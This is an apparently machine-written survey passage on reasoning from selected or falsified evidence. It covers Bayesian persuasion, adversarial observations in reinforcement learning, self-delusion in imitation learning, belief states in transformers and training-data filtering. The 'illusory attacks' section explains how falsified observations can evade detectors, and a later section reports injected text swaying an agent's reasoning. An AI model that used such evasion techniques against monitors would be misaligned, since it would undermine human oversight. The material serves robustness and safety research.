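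Including some bad news is not a reliable sign of honesty. Jiang (2019), in *Disclosure Games with Large Evidence Spaces*, reaches a similar conclusion about hedge funds, which trade privately before they open to investors. A manager can hide when trading began and drop the earliest returns, but cannot pick out good weeks from the middle. In equilibrium, some managers include earlier losses that they could have dropped, even though a later start would make the record look better, and investors do not think less of them. If every manager with a poor record published nothing, an empty record would look so bad that managers with only slightly poor records would prefer to publish theirs in full.

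### Choosing the experiment in advance

An interested source may also choose what evidence to produce. Emir Kamenica and Matthew Gentzkow introduced the standard model, Bayesian persuasion, in 2011. A sender publicly commits to an experiment and to reporting its result, and a receiver then updates by Bayes' rule and acts. The sender picks the experiment that leads to the most favourable actions on average.

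Their best-known example is a prosecutor who wants convictions and a judge who convicts if the probability of guilt is at least 1/2. Suppose 30 of every 100 defendants are guilty. An investigation that always revealed the truth would produce 30 convictions. The prosecutor instead chooses one that incriminates all the guilty defendants and 3/7 of the innocent ones, so it incriminates 30 guilty and 30 innocent defendants. An incriminated defendant is guilty with probability 1/2, and the judge convicts all 60. The judge knows how the investigation works and updates correctly, but the prosecutor has chosen how much the investigation reveals.

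This depends on the prosecutor being unable to investigate further in secret. In *Bayesian Persuasion with Selective Disclosure*, Dai, Fudenberg and Pei (2026) let the sender run additional private experiments after the public one and reveal only the results it likes. The receiver can verify any experiment the sender reveals, but does not know how many the sender could run. They compare the sender to drug companies, which must register some trials in advance but can run others later. They cite a finding that only about 41% of 4,209 trials reported results within the one-year legal deadline.

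The main example has three actions, which could be a doctor prescribing a drug to no patients, to some or to all. The company values these at 0, 2 and 3. The doctor prescribes to some patients if the probability that the drug works is at least 1/3, and to all if it is at least 2/3. If the prior is 1/4, the company's best public trial always succeeds if the drug works and succeeds two times in three if it does not. A success raises the doctor's probability to exactly 1/3. This trial gives the company an average value of 1.5, compared with 0.75 if the trial revealed whether the drug works.

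After a success, however, the company would like to run a second, decisive trial in secret and publish it only if the drug works. That would raise its payoff from 2 to 3 if the drug works and leave it unchanged otherwise. The doctor can foresee this and so treats silence as evidence against the drug. If the doctor thinks there is an even chance that the company ran such a trial, silence lowers the probability that the drug works from 1/3 to 1/5. The public trial's success is then no longer enough to persuade the doctor to prescribe, because the company could be hiding a bad result.

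Dai and colleagues call a belief "credible" if the sender would not gain by proving any state that the belief leaves possible. The doctor's belief of 1/3 is not credible, because the company would gain by proving that the drug works. The judge's belief of 1/2 is credible, because it already leads to a conviction and the prosecutor cannot do better.

Their main theorem covers cases where the sender always prefers higher actions and the receiver finds them more attractive in higher states. If the best public experiment leads only to credible beliefs, the sender can do as well as in the original model, whatever the receiver thinks about secret experiments. If it leads to any belief that is not credible, the sender does worse in every equilibrium under some forms of uncertainty about the number of secret experiments. The theorem assumes finitely many states and actions, and a single best public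 experiment.

As in Gao's model, the problem arises when the receiver doesn't know how much evidence the source could have. If the doctor knew that the company could run exactly three more trials, the company could run three that were certain to be uninformative and publish them all to prove it had hidden nothing. If the doctor is almost certain of the number, there is still an equilibrium in which the company does nearly as well as in the original model. But if any number of secret trials is possible, there is also an equilibrium in which the company reveals everything at the start, because the doctor assumes the worst about any question it leaves open.

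### Audiences that don't correct for selection

All of these receivers reason about what they have not seen. In *Strategic Disclosure and the Design of Attention*, Cao and Sun (2026) instead study an audience that averages what it sees. Two advocates want to move this average in opposite directions, and each can publish or withhold genuine studies from its own collection. An institution cannot force them to publish, but it can decide how much space each gets.

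Suppose one study in five estimates a policy's effect at 9 and the rest estimate it at 4, so the true average is 5. An advocate for a high estimate wants to publish only the 9s, and an opponent wants to publish only the 4s. If the audience saw equal numbers of each, it would settle on 6.5, because the rare result would count as much as the common one.

Cao and Sun's solution is to give both advocates equal space, assign each slot to a particular study in advance, and leave the slot empty if the advocate withholds that study. The advocate for a high estimate publishes only the 9s, which fill one fifth of its slots, and its opponent publishes only the 4s, which fill four fifths. The published studies are therefore 20% 9s and 80% 4s, and the audience reaches the correct average of 5 without having to think about selection.

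This fails if the advocates can move unused space to other studies. Each then fills all its slots with results that suit it, and the audience again arrives at 6.5. With a wider range of results, each advocate would publish only its most extreme ones, and the average would no longer depend on what the studies as a whole show.

Even with fixed slots, equal space is guaranteed to work only if both collections are large and come from the same population of studies. If the two populations differ, the right division can depend on the fact the audience is trying to learn. Withholding studies also makes the final estimate less precise than publishing them all would. Cao and Sun cite experiments in which people are not sceptical enough of selected evidence, but the experiments do not show that people ignore selection completely, as the model's audience does.

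Courts also rely on opposing advocates. In theory, Yudkowsky says, one side or the other will have a motive to present each piece of evidence. He thinks this works almost as well as a single curious investigator when there are only two possible answers, but many questions have more. In Cao and Sun's example, both sides present everything that helps them, but the audience can still be badly wrong if it gives rare and common findings equal weight.

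### What a computable listener can believe

A listener who corrects for selection has to reason about the speaker as well as the facts. Abram Demski's *Thinking About Filtered Evidence Is (Very!) Hard* (2020) argues that no computer program can do this in full generality, even if the speaker is honest and the next statement is easy to predict. Demski makes four assumptions about the listener:

- It gives some positive probability to the speaker listing any set of statements that a computer program could list.
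- It distinguishes X from "the speaker claims X at time t", and is certain of X given that claim, whenever the claim has positive probability. The speaker may leave things out but does not lie.
- Its probabilities for X and for "not X" never add up to more than 1. It doesn't need to recognise every logical consequence of what it believes.
- A computer program can calculate its probabilities.

Suppose the speaker starts listing the theorems of Peano arithmetic, a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers. A program can list them all by working through every possible proof, so the listener gives some probability to the hypothesis that the speaker will list them this way. As the speaker continues, rival hypotheses fail, and this one's probability eventually rises above 1/2.

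From then on, the listener gives every theorem a probability above 1/2 of eventually appearing on the list. It trusts the speaker, so it must also give every theorem a probability above 1/2 of being true, including those it has not yet heard. If the axioms refute a statement, its negation is a theorem, so the listener must give the statement a probability below 1/2.

A program that calculated these probabilities could therefore separate every statement the axioms prove from every statement they refute. Logicians have proved that no program can do this if the axioms are consistent, so the four assumptions cannot all hold.

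Making the listener less trusting does not help much. If the listener is unsure whether the speaker is honest, the same argument applies to what it believes conditional on the speaker being honest. Demski concludes that strict Bayesian updating does not adequately model how a limited agent should handle filtered evidence. Such an agent may need hypotheses that predict what it will hear without also assigning a probability to every claim about the world.

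One reader asked why the listener could not be mistaken about which statements are theorems, for example by giving a particular theorem only a 1% chance of ever appearing on the list. Demski replied that this would contradict what the listener already believes. The hypothesis that the speaker will list every theorem implies that this one will appear, so the listener must consider its appearance at least as probable as the hypothesis.

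The same reader objected that the problem came from requiring the listener to know now everything that a program will eventually output, and had little to do with honesty or filtering. Demski answered that Bayesian probability cannot express a consequence that the listener has not worked out yet, because a hypothesis implies all its consequences immediately. Another reader suggested that the answer depends on what it means to believe something. If it means acting in the best way given that the thing is true, the listener can believe that the speaker is honest or that the speaker will list every theorem, but not both.

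The objection about filtering is good, because the speaker in the proof has no stake in the answer and eventually lists every theorem. Demski largely accepted this, saying the result came from confusion about filtered evidence but would be better framed as a limit on learning mathematical beliefs. The result does not prevent a listener from handling the coin, the used cars or the drug trials, where the possible statements are limited and a short calculation gives the answer.

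## Observations falsified by an adversary

The interested sources in the last section could hide evidence but not forge it. An adversary that controls the interface can report a false state of the world. If someone falsifies a ship's satellite navigation signal, for example, the ship's actual position doesn't change, but the crew steers by the wrong one.

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations*, call their model of this situation the state-adversarial Markov decision process. Each step has four parts:

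1. The world is in state s, which the adversary can see.
2. The adversary picks a false or true report ŝ from B(s), the set of reports it can make in that state.
3. The agent sees only ŝ and chooses an action a with probability π(a | ŝ).
4. The world moves on from the true state s, with probabilities T(s′ | s, a), and the agent earns the true reward.

The adversary tries to minimise the agent's total reward. The set B(s) limits what it can show the agent, for example to positions within ten metres of the true one.

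### Fixed and adaptive adversaries

Suppose a robot is either indoors or outdoors. At each step it can stay where it is or go through the door, and it earns a reward of 1 if the step ends indoors. Each reward counts for 1% less than the one before, so a robot that earns 1 at every step has a total of 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100. With true reports of its location, the robot can earn this total by going in if it starts outdoors and then staying there.

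If the adversary always reports the wrong place, the same robot walks out if it starts indoors, and then stays outdoors, so its total is 0. But a robot that knows about this adversary can reverse every report and get 100 again. *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2021) proves that any fixed adversary of this kind turns the problem into a POMDP. The adversary's rule for choosing reports becomes the observation function, and the agent can update its beliefs in the usual way.

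An adversary that knows the robot's policy can adapt to it. If the robot reverses every report, the adversary tells the truth and the total is 0 again. *What is the Solution for State-Adversarial Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning?* (Han, Su and colleagues, 2022) uses a two-robot version of this example to show that no single observation function describes such an adversary, because the most harmful reports depend on the policy. An agent could still put a prior on possible adversaries, which would make the problem a POMDP again, but it would have no guarantee against the worst of them.

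### Why there may be no best policy

A stationary policy responds only to the latest report and always by the same rule. If an agent sees the true state, some stationary policy is the best one from every starting state, and it never needs to choose at random. Neither is true in general with an adaptive adversary. The table gives the robot's total reward against the worst reports for each policy:

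| Policy | Starting outdoors | Starting indoors |
|---|---|---|
| Believe the reports | 0 | 0 |
| Always stay | 0 | 100 |
| Always use the door | 50.25 | 49.75 |
| Toss a fair coin at each step | 50 | 50 |

A policy that is best from both starting places must guarantee 100 from indoors, so the robot must never leave, whichever report it gets. But then it also never goes in when it starts outdoors, where tossing a coin would do better. So no stationary policy is best from both places.

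Tossing a coin guarantees at least 50 from either place, which no deterministic stationary policy can do. The adversary cannot exploit the coin toss because the robot tosses the coin whatever the report. The advantage over always using the door is tiny here, but in the three-state example that Zhang and colleagues (2020) used to prove these results, a coin toss guarantees 50, while the best deterministic policy guarantees only about 33.

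Han and colleagues set a weaker goal: finding the policy with the highest worst-case total averaged over the possible starting states. They prove that such a policy always exists if there are finitely many states and actions. If the robot is equally likely to start in either place, the best possible average is 50, and any policy that ignores the reports achieves it. If the robot starts indoors nine times in ten, the best policy is to always stay, which gives an average of 90.

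Memory can help much more. Suppose the robot sees its true reward after each step and the adversary cannot change it. The robot can toss a coin on the first step to decide whether to stay or use the door. After that, it stays if its last reward was 1 and uses the door if it was 0. Every step after the first ends indoors, so its total reward averages 99.5 from either starting place.

Remembering past reports can help an agent if the adversary's strategy is fixed. Zhang and colleagues (2021) describe a grid with a target and several traps, where the adversary can report the agent's position only as a square next to the true one. An agent using the policy that works best when reports are true repeatedly walks into a trap. A policy with only eight memory states earned close to the maximum reward against the same adversary. However, a solver had computed that policy for this adversary, which could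 not adapt to it.

### False observations that look normal

Sometimes an agent cannot detect that its observations are false. Suppose the robot is equally likely to start indoors or outdoors, and the adversary reverses every report. The first report is still "indoors" half the time, and the reported place still changes only when the robot uses the door. The reports and actions together therefore have the same distribution as they would if the reports were true.

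*Illusory Attacks* (Franzmeyer, McAleer and colleagues, 2022) measures how detectable an adversary is by the relative entropy (Kullback–Leibler divergence) of P to Q. Here P(h) is the probability of a history h of observations and actions when the reports are true, and Q(h) is its probability when the adversary supplies the reports. If the divergence is zero, any test based on the history flags false reports exactly as often as true ones, however far the false reports are from the truth. The paper calls this a perfect illusory attack, and it is another instance of the identifiability problem.

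A small divergence also limits detection. If the divergence over a whole episode is 0.1 (using natural logarithms), a detector that wrongly flags 3% of normal episodes can catch at most about 17% of falsified ones.

An adversary that avoids detection can usually do less harm. In a one-step example by Franzmeyer and colleagues, the world starts in one of two states, with probabilities 1/3 and 2/3. An adversary that doesn't care about detection can lower the agent's expected reward from 1 to 0. One that must keep the reported frequencies at 1/3 and 2/3 has to report the true state a third of the time, and can lower the expected reward only to 1/6.

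They then tested a detector on four simulated control tasks. They trained it on episodes with true observations and set it to flag about 3% of them by mistake. The agents had also trained with true observations and did not learn during the test. Each result is an average over five sets of 200 episodes. The table gives the agent's reward, with the share of episodes the detector flagged in brackets:

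| Task | True reports | Attack that ignores detection | Attack trained to avoid detection | Perfect illusory attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balance a pole on a cart | 500 (3%) | 9 (100%) | 11 (4%) | 30 (3%) |
| Hold a pendulum upright | −189 (3%) | −1,387 (100%) | −980 (4%) | −1,205 (3%) |
| Run on two legs | 2,595 (3%) | −1,644 (100%) | −241 (0%) | 6 (3%) |
| Hop on one leg | 958 (3%) | −762 (96%) | −261 (2%) | 679 (3%) |

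The detector caught nearly all the attacks that ignored detection but did no better than chance on the other two kinds. It flagged the perfect attacks about as often as true reports, even though they could distort observations five times as much as the other attacks. But the perfect attacks reduced the reward on the hopping task by only 29%.

Franzmeyer and colleagues also tested ten graduate-level students who did not know the purpose of the study. The students watched normal videos of the pole and the pendulum, then judged whether each of 42 short clips showed the same system. They marked 34.2% of the normal clips as different, and 32.4% of the clips from attacks trained to avoid detection. They marked 81.4% and 83.3% of the clips from the two kinds of ordinary attack as different. With only ten people, the study could have missed a modest difference between the first two rates. The clips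 of the pole were only ten frames long, and people might do better with longer clips.

### What makes false reports detectable

A second source of information helps if the adversary can't control it. Suppose the robot has a thermometer that correctly distinguishes indoors from outdoors 80% of the time. The thermometer will agree with the reports 80% of the time if they are all true, but only 20% of the time if they are all reversed, so the robot will soon notice a complete reversal. If one report in ten is false, agreement falls only to 74%, which could take a few hundred readings to detect. This assumes that the adversary can neither change the thermometer's readings nor predict its errors.

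The true reward would work the same way, but Franzmeyer and colleagues assume the agent has no independent reward signal while under attack. They call for better protection of the channels that carry observations. Adding sensors is not enough if the adversary can reach them too, and the paper cites earlier attacks on vehicles that combine several kinds of sensor.

An agent that knows how the world works can also detect some false reports, such as one that a car has jumped across town in a second. However, this catches only reports that conflict with what the agent knows, and the robot's reversed reports are consistent with everything it knows about the door. The robot could detect the reversal if it knew that it started indoors nine times in ten, because the first report would then be "outdoors" nine times in ten.

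A known limit on the adversary can make false reports less harmful, even though it may not reveal which reports are false. If a car's reported position is never off by more than five metres, the driver can avoid a wall by keeping the reported position more than five metres from it. If no report is possible in more than one state, each report identifies the true state, even when the report is false.

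### Training agents to withstand false reports

Training can address two weaknesses. A neural network may choose very different actions for almost identical observations. A policy can also be fragile even if the network is perfectly reliable, as in the grid with traps, where the agent used a simple lookup table.

For the first weakness, Zhang and colleagues (2020) penalise the agent during training if a permitted false report would change its action much. They justify this with a limit on how much reward an adversary can take away:

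largest loss ≤ 2[1 + γ/(1 − γ)²] × Rₘₐₓ × D

Here γ is the discount factor (0.99 for the robot), Rₘₐₓ is the largest reward in a single step, and D is the largest change in action probabilities that a permitted false report can cause. If D is zero, the adversary can do no harm. But the limit is very loose. With γ = 0.99 and rewards between 0 and 1, the agent can never lose more than 100, so the formula is useful only if D is less than about 0.005.

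The penalty worked much better than one would expect from this limit. It also worked better than including false observations in the training data, a method that often made agents perform worse. On a hopping task, an agent with standard training earned a reward of 3,168 with true observations and 733 under the strongest attack. Falsifying half of the training observations reduced these figures to 174 and 42. An agent trained with the penalty instead earned 3,523 and 1,403.

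For the second weakness, Zhang and colleagues (2021) trained an adversary alongside the agent, improving each in turn. They also gave some agents a memory of past observations. The results for a simulated two-legged runner were:

| Training | True observations | Strongest attack |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 7,117 | −660 |
| Standard, with memory | 5,609 | −886 |
| Penalty for changing actions | 3,632 | 3,028 |
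| Trained adversary, with memory | 5,766 | 2,485 |
| Trained adversary, memory and penalty | 6,157 | 4,806 |

Memory alone did not help this agent, probably because standard training did not teach it to use memory against false observations. Combining all three methods produced the most robust agent on each of the four tasks tested, although the runner still earned less reward than a standard agent when the observations were true.

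Results like these show only how an agent performs against the attacks tested. On a task with a four-legged robot, an agent trained with the penalty scored 3,412 under the strongest of the older attacks but 2,511 under a new one that Zhang and colleagues introduced in 2021. An agent's worst-case score may therefore be lower than any published score.

A mathematical guarantee avoids this problem, but it is hard to obtain. In the video game Pong, Zhang and colleagues (2020) proved that changing each pixel by up to 1/255 of the brightness range would not alter any of the agent's actions. In the more complicated game RoadRunner, they could prove this for only 47.5% of actions. They thought that in most tasks it was impossible to guarantee a minimum total reward. Researchers are still working on such guarantees, for example in *Certifying Lower Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning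 under Adversarial State Perturbations* (2026).

Training against the worst case can make an agent too cautious when nobody is attacking it. Belaire, Sinha and Varakantham (2024), in *On Minimizing Adversarial Counterfactual Error in Adversarial RL*, have the agent estimate which true states could have led to an observation, given that an adversary may have chosen it. Training then balances the reward the agent would earn without an adversary against an estimate of how much an adversary could take away. They report better results than leading methods on simulated robots, Atari games and highway driving. One of those methods adapts to its adversary over 800 complete runs, and they point out that this would not help a self-driving car that crashes on its first run.

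The strength of the adversary used in training also matters. *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that the effects of false observations build up over an episode. An adversary that is too strong may make the task impossible, so the agent learns nothing, but one that is too weak doesn't make the agent robust.

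## Learning from data that someone else recorded or filtered

Accurate records can also mislead an agent if the person who made them knew something that the records leave out. Designers often train an agent to imitate an expert. They train a model to predict what comes next in records of the expert's actions and the results, then let it take whatever action it predicts the expert would take. Language models begin this way too, by learning to predict text whose writers knew and saw much that they never wrote down.

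### The prize and the frog

*Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) describes two boxes, one with a prize and one with a frog. The prize is equally likely to be in either box. An expert learns where it is and opens that box. The records list which box the expert opened and what was in it, but not what the expert knew. Half of them read "box 1, prize" and the other half "box 2, prize".

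A model trained on these records predicts the expert well. Before the expert acts, the model gives each box a probability of 1/2. Once the expert opens box 1, the model predicts a prize with certainty, which is correct.

Now the model chooses the box itself. It has no information about where the prize is, so it follows its own prediction and picks a box at random, say box 1. That choice enters the history where the expert's choice used to be, and the model again predicts a prize with certainty. It would have made the same prediction after picking box 2. The correct probability of a prize is 1/2, because a random choice is no evidence of where the prize is. Ortega and colleagues call this mistake self-delusion.

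Their remedy is to treat the agent's own action as an intervention, a change that comes from outside the process that produced the records. Let θ be the location of the prize, a the chosen box and o what is in it. If the agent treats its action as evidence, its belief is

P(θ | a, o) ∝ P(θ) P(a | θ) P(o | θ, a)

If it treats the action as an intervention, written do(a), its belief is

P(θ | do(a), o) ∝ P(θ) P(o | θ, a)

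The only difference is P(a | θ), the probability that an expert who knew θ would have chosen a. Without that factor, the choice of box leaves the belief about θ at 1/2, and

P(prize | do(box 1)) = 1 × 1/2 + 0 × 1/2 = 1/2

The agent still learns from the results of its actions. If it finds a frog, it knows the prize is in the other box. The belief update for a POMDP already works this way, because it uses the action only to select the transition rule and observation function.

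Self-delusion does more damage over a series of choices. Ortega and colleagues describe five slot machines, one of which pays out 75% of the time and the others 25%. An expert who knows the best machine plays it 60% of the time and each of the others 10%. The table shows what each play does to the model's odds that the machine it played is the best one, compared with any one of the others:

| Result of the play | Own choice treated as evidence | Own choice treated as an intervention |
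|---|---|---|
| Win | multiplied by 18 | multiplied by 3 |
| Loss | multiplied by 2 | divided by 3 |

A deluded model therefore becomes more confident in a machine even after losing on it. In one run of 20 rounds, the model played the same bad machine 19 times and won five times. It settled on a bad machine in two of its three runs. In the three runs where the model treated its choices as interventions, it was mostly playing the best machine by the end.

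### When recorded data are enough

The remedy requires the agent to know how the hidden fact, the action and the result depend on one another, which the records may not show. If the boxes were filled only after the expert chose one, and the prize always went into that box, the records would look the same, but the model's own choice would lead to a prize with probability 1. No number of expert records can distinguish the two cases, so this is another failure of identifiability. To tell them apart, somebody has to know the order of events or let an uninformed agent open boxes until it finds a frog, which could not happen if the prize always went into the chosen box.

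Recorded data are enough if they include everything the expert acted on. Once the agent can see θ, it learns nothing more about θ from its own choice, and both formulas give the same answer. The delusion is also negligible if the agent can infer θ from its observations. Otherwise, the designer has to add assumptions about what the expert might have known.

If the expert is still available, Ortega and colleagues recommend "counterfactual teaching":

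1. The model predicts the expert's next action, then takes an action of its own.
2. The world responds to the model's action.
3. The expert, who knows θ, reveals what they would have done.
4. Training penalises the model for giving the expert's action a low probability.

The model's history now contains its own uninformed actions, so the model learns that these actions are not evidence about θ. Old records cannot replace the expert here, because if the model's action differs from the recorded one, the record does not show what would have happened next. A different record that starts with the model's action may come from a situation with a different θ. Ortega and colleagues left open how to train such an agent from records alone.

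In a conversation with a language model, the user's words are observations, but the model's own earlier words are actions. A model that does not distinguish them will suffer delusions, treating what it said as evidence about the world. Ortega and colleagues also warn that if a model's output ends up on the web and in later training data, retraining will reinforce these delusions.

### Training on the agent's own actions

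In *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models*, Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues (2024) imagine a language model that has no information about who wrote a research paper and guesses "Maxwell". People who name an author usually know who it was, so the model treats the name in its own answer as evidence that Maxwell wrote the paper, and builds on the mistake. Douglas and colleagues call this "auto-suggestive delusion", a term Ortega and colleagues had also used.

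They argue that further training on the agent's own actions removes the delusion. In the box example, the new records would include the model's random choices and what it found, so half of them would end with a frog. A model trained on these records would predict a prize with probability 1/2. This training needs no expert, but somebody has to let the agent act and record the true results.

Douglas and colleagues tested this on a simulated padlock with 15 switches. Ten have the same correct setting in every game, and the correct settings of the other five are chosen at random each time. The expert always knows the whole code, so every expert record ends with an open padlock. A model trained on these records could learn the ten fixed settings but could only guess the rest, and it greatly overestimated the chance that the padlock would open.

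They measured the delusion by the relative entropy between the true and predicted probabilities that the next observation would be an open padlock. Further training on the model's own games, with failures labelled as failures, reduced this from 1.3863 to 0.1773. The model's success rate at finding the code barely changed, from 16.3% to 17.1%, because it could not learn the next random setting from its own games. The expert records had still been useful, since a model trained only on random play succeeded 0.05% of the time.

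The same retraining helps with a related problem, in which the model's predictions reflect other people's future mistakes. Suppose a player chooses a diamond or a heart three times. Three diamonds always win, starting with a heart wins half the time, and anything else loses. Among random players, a quarter of those who start with a diamond win. A model trained on their games and asked to imitate a winner will start with a heart two-thirds of the time, even though it would have followed a first diamond with two more. If it is repeatedly retrained on its own winning games, its probability of starting with a diamond rises from 1/3 to 1/2, then to 2/3 and 4/5. Douglas and colleagues prove that repeating this leads to an optimal policy, provided that the original players sometimes tried every action.

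These demonstrations used small models and simple games. Developers already train language models on their own outputs, for example with reinforcement learning from human feedback, which should reduce the problem. But text in a model's own voice can still strongly influence it. In *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026), researchers interrupted an agent's written reasoning about a grid and added a sentence claiming that a second look at the grid showed the agent's second-choice action to be correct.

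The agent always switched to the new action if it had given less than a 70% probability to the one it would otherwise have taken. Even when that probability was at least 95%, it switched 62.5% of the time. Adding a neutral sentence of similar form showed that the effect came mainly from the content. The agent was relying on a second look that had never happened, though this is not a pure case of self-delusion, because an agent that reasons in writing should usually rely on its earlier conclusions.

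### Belief states inside trained networks

Self-delusion was possible in the box example only because the model had learned to infer the prize's location, which appears nowhere in its data. In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) looked for inferences of this kind inside a transformer, the type of neural network behind most language models.

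One of their examples explains why a network that only predicts the next symbol would need beliefs about hidden states. A source endlessly repeats 0, 1 and a random bit. An observer who has seen only "01" knows that the random bit comes next. One who has seen only "10" knows that a fixed symbol comes next, but not whether it is the 0 or the 1. Both should give the next symbol an even chance of being 0. But if it is 0, the first observer should expect another 0 and the second should expect a 1. A network that remembered only its prediction for the next symbol would lose the distinction it needs to predict the symbol after that.

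In their main experiment, Shai and colleagues trained a transformer on sequences from a source with three hidden states and three symbols. They calculated the correct belief state after every possible input sequence. Each belief consists of three probabilities, so it can be drawn as a point in a triangle, and together the points form a fractal. They used linear regression to predict these points from 64 numbers inside the network. The predictions closely reproduced the fractal, although the training data did not include the hidden states.

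A regression with so many input variables might find a pattern that isn't there, so they ran several checks. The fractal emerged gradually during training. A regression fitted to 20% of the inputs also worked on the other 80%. When they shuffled which belief belonged to which input, the predicted points collapsed into the centre of the triangle.

A second source produced two random bits followed by a third that depended on whether the first two matched. Many different beliefs about this source lead to the same prediction for the next symbol, but the network represented more than that prediction. Distances between its representations closely followed distances between the correct beliefs (R² = 0.95), and followed differences between the next-symbol predictions much less closely (R² = 0.31). The beliefs were spread over several layers, and no single layer represented them well.

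*Constrained belief updates explain geometric structures in transformer representations* (2025) reports that recurrent networks, an older design, contain the same geometry. It also offers an account of how transformers build this geometry through the mechanism that moves information between positions in a text. Neither result shows that large language models hold correct beliefs about the world. Shai and colleagues used sources with at most five hidden states, while ordinary text would have far more than a network could represent without compression. They also did not test whether the network uses these representations for Bayesian updates.

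### Inferring a withheld fact

A network that tracks hidden states within one sequence might also combine clues from thousands of separate documents. Treutlein and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Connecting the Dots* by fine-tuning GPT-3.5 on statements about the distance and direction between known cities and places identified only by codes such as "City 50337". One of these places was Paris, but the training data never said so. All the known cities were at least 2,000 kilometres away from it, so no single statement identified it.

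An accurate distance from one known place puts the hidden city on a circle, a second distance leaves at most two points, and a third is usually enough to tell which is right. After training on about 5,000 statements for each of five hidden cities, the model named the right city 56% of the time. It could also use what it had inferred to answer other questions. When asked to choose a typical food, with dishes from neighbouring countries as the alternatives, it gave the right one an average probability of 57%. The model did this without seeing the statements again or reasoning in writing.

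In another task, the models saw only individual coin flips. A statistician would need at least 122 flips to tell, with 90% confidence, whether a coin lands heads 70% or 80% of the time. For 22 of 24 GPT-3.5 models and all eight GPT-4 models, Treutlein and colleagues could tell which coin the model had trained on from the probabilities it gave for the two biases.

They called the ability unreliable. GPT-3.5 did poorly when it had to identify a pair of unnamed functions from a mixture of their outputs, and all the training sets were unusually pure. They therefore thought it unlikely that the models of 2024 could piece together dangerous knowledge in this way. But GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on all four tasks used to compare the two, and today's models are far more capable than either.

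Later work extended the finding to other kinds of inference. *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (2025) describes an experiment in which models trained to make risky choices could report that they were risky. *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) finds that models use facts from earlier training to explain new examples. The paper also discusses evidence that models absorb more from a source whose statements fit later training data than from one whose statements conflict with it. To that extent, they learn something about the source as well as the world.

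Traits can even pass between models through data that seem unrelated to them. Researchers told one model to be obsessed with cats and had it generate sequences of numbers. A second model trained on those numbers sometimes showed a preference for cats as well. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) attributes this to LoRA, a method of further training that saves compute by adjusting only a small number of added weights. If that is right, developers who filter data before full-scale training have less reason to worry about the effect. The effect also occurs in OpenAI models, but OpenAI does not publish the details of its service's training method.

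### Removing text before training

Filtering works better when the remaining data contain few clues to the removed facts. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) removed documents related to biological weapons before training language models with 6.9 billion parameters. Their stricter filter dropped every document that contained at least two terms from a list, removing 8.42% of the documents in the main stage of training and 9.36% in a shorter final stage. On questions about the removed topics, the filtered models scored no better than chance when they had to judge each answer without seeing the alternatives. On other subjects, they did about as well as an unfiltered model.

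A model can retain knowledge that doesn't show in its answers, so O'Brien and colleagues tried to bring out any such knowledge with up to 10,000 steps of further training on about 300 million tokens (words or parts of words) of text on the removed topics. The filtered models were more than ten times as resistant to this as models that had learned the material and then been trained to suppress it. Further training on ordinary encyclopedia articles undid the suppression, but it did not increase the filtered models' knowledge of the removed topics.

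O'Brien and colleagues found that a filtered model still answered questions well when they gave it the relevant passage. A model with access to a search engine could therefore look up what the filter had removed, although its user could often search for the same material.

Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed individual tokens from training data instead of whole documents. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. An unfiltered model could predict medical text as well as their largest filtered model, which had 1.8 billion parameters, with 1/7,000 of the computing power. When whole documents were removed, the 1/7,000 became about 1/30. Both methods became more effective as the models grew.

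One reason to filter in such detail is that a document about something else can contain a useful fragment. OpenAI's GPT-2 trained on English documents but picked up some basic French from the occasional French phrases in them. When Rathi and Radford deliberately mislabelled some tokens, even a small increase in errors made the filter much less effective. Removing far more text could make up for this in larger models, but it somewhat weakened their other abilities. Rathi and Radford also warn that the trend with size could reverse, because a sufficiently capable model might learn a great deal from the few examples that get through.

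A cut-off date is another kind of filter. In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) describe a 13-billion-parameter model trained only on text from before 1931. They measured how improbable short descriptions of historical events were under the model. According to a passage quoted in Boing Boing's *Talkie is an AI language model trained only on pre-1931 texts*, this improbability rose for events after the cut-off, especially those of the 1950s and 1960s, and then levelled off. One would expect this if the model had learned little about later events, although changes in vocabulary could also contribute.

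*A Language Model from 1913* (2026) finds a similar rise around the cut-off dates of its own models. It also tests them on 2,344 events, because correct answers about events after the cut-off can reveal that modern text has leaked into the data. Correct answers about earlier events don't prove that the data are clean, since they could have come from a modern history book.

### When the learner rebuilds the belief

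A filter can remove a belief completely if the remaining data would be equally probable whether or not the belief were true. The belief that the city is Paris doesn't meet this condition, because a different city would have different distances. The result of a particular laboratory experiment comes closer, since few documents outside the specialist literature depend on it. In practice, a filter can also succeed when some clues remain, if they are too few or too difficult for the learner to combine, though this may not last as learners improve.

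O'Brien and colleagues suggest that the same distinction explains why filtering often fails to remove general tendencies, such as writing abusive text. Precise scientific facts come from a small share of the documents, but a model can learn to be abusive from many kinds of ordinary writing. In some earlier experiments, filtering out toxic text even made models easier to provoke into bad behaviour after safety training. This explanation is still a hypothesis, and O'Brien and colleagues tested only one area of knowledge.

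Replacing true text with false text is not a reliable alternative. O'Brien and colleagues added documents with incorrect biology to the training data, expecting this to make the models more resistant. The added documents did not clearly improve on filtering, and they often raised the filtered models' scores on the forbidden topics. The researchers suspect that the false documents still made the models familiar enough with the subject to help them guess answers.

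The records of the prize and the frog were also filtered, in a sense, because they left out what the expert knew. The model inferred this knowledge from the expert's choices. The resulting beliefs were correct while it was watching the expert but false as soon as it acted for itself. Removing more of the record, such as the contents of the boxes, would not have taught the model that its own choices were uninformed. It needed either the missing information or experience of opening a box and finding a frog.

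## Learning when rewards are hidden

An agent can learn from its mistakes only if it finds out about them. A grower who sells an apple without tasting it may never learn that it was rotten, and a spam filter that hides a genuine message may never get a complaint. In both cases, the feedback is missing rather than false. The agent must decide how much reward to give up to learn the consequences of its choices.

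### Partial monitoring

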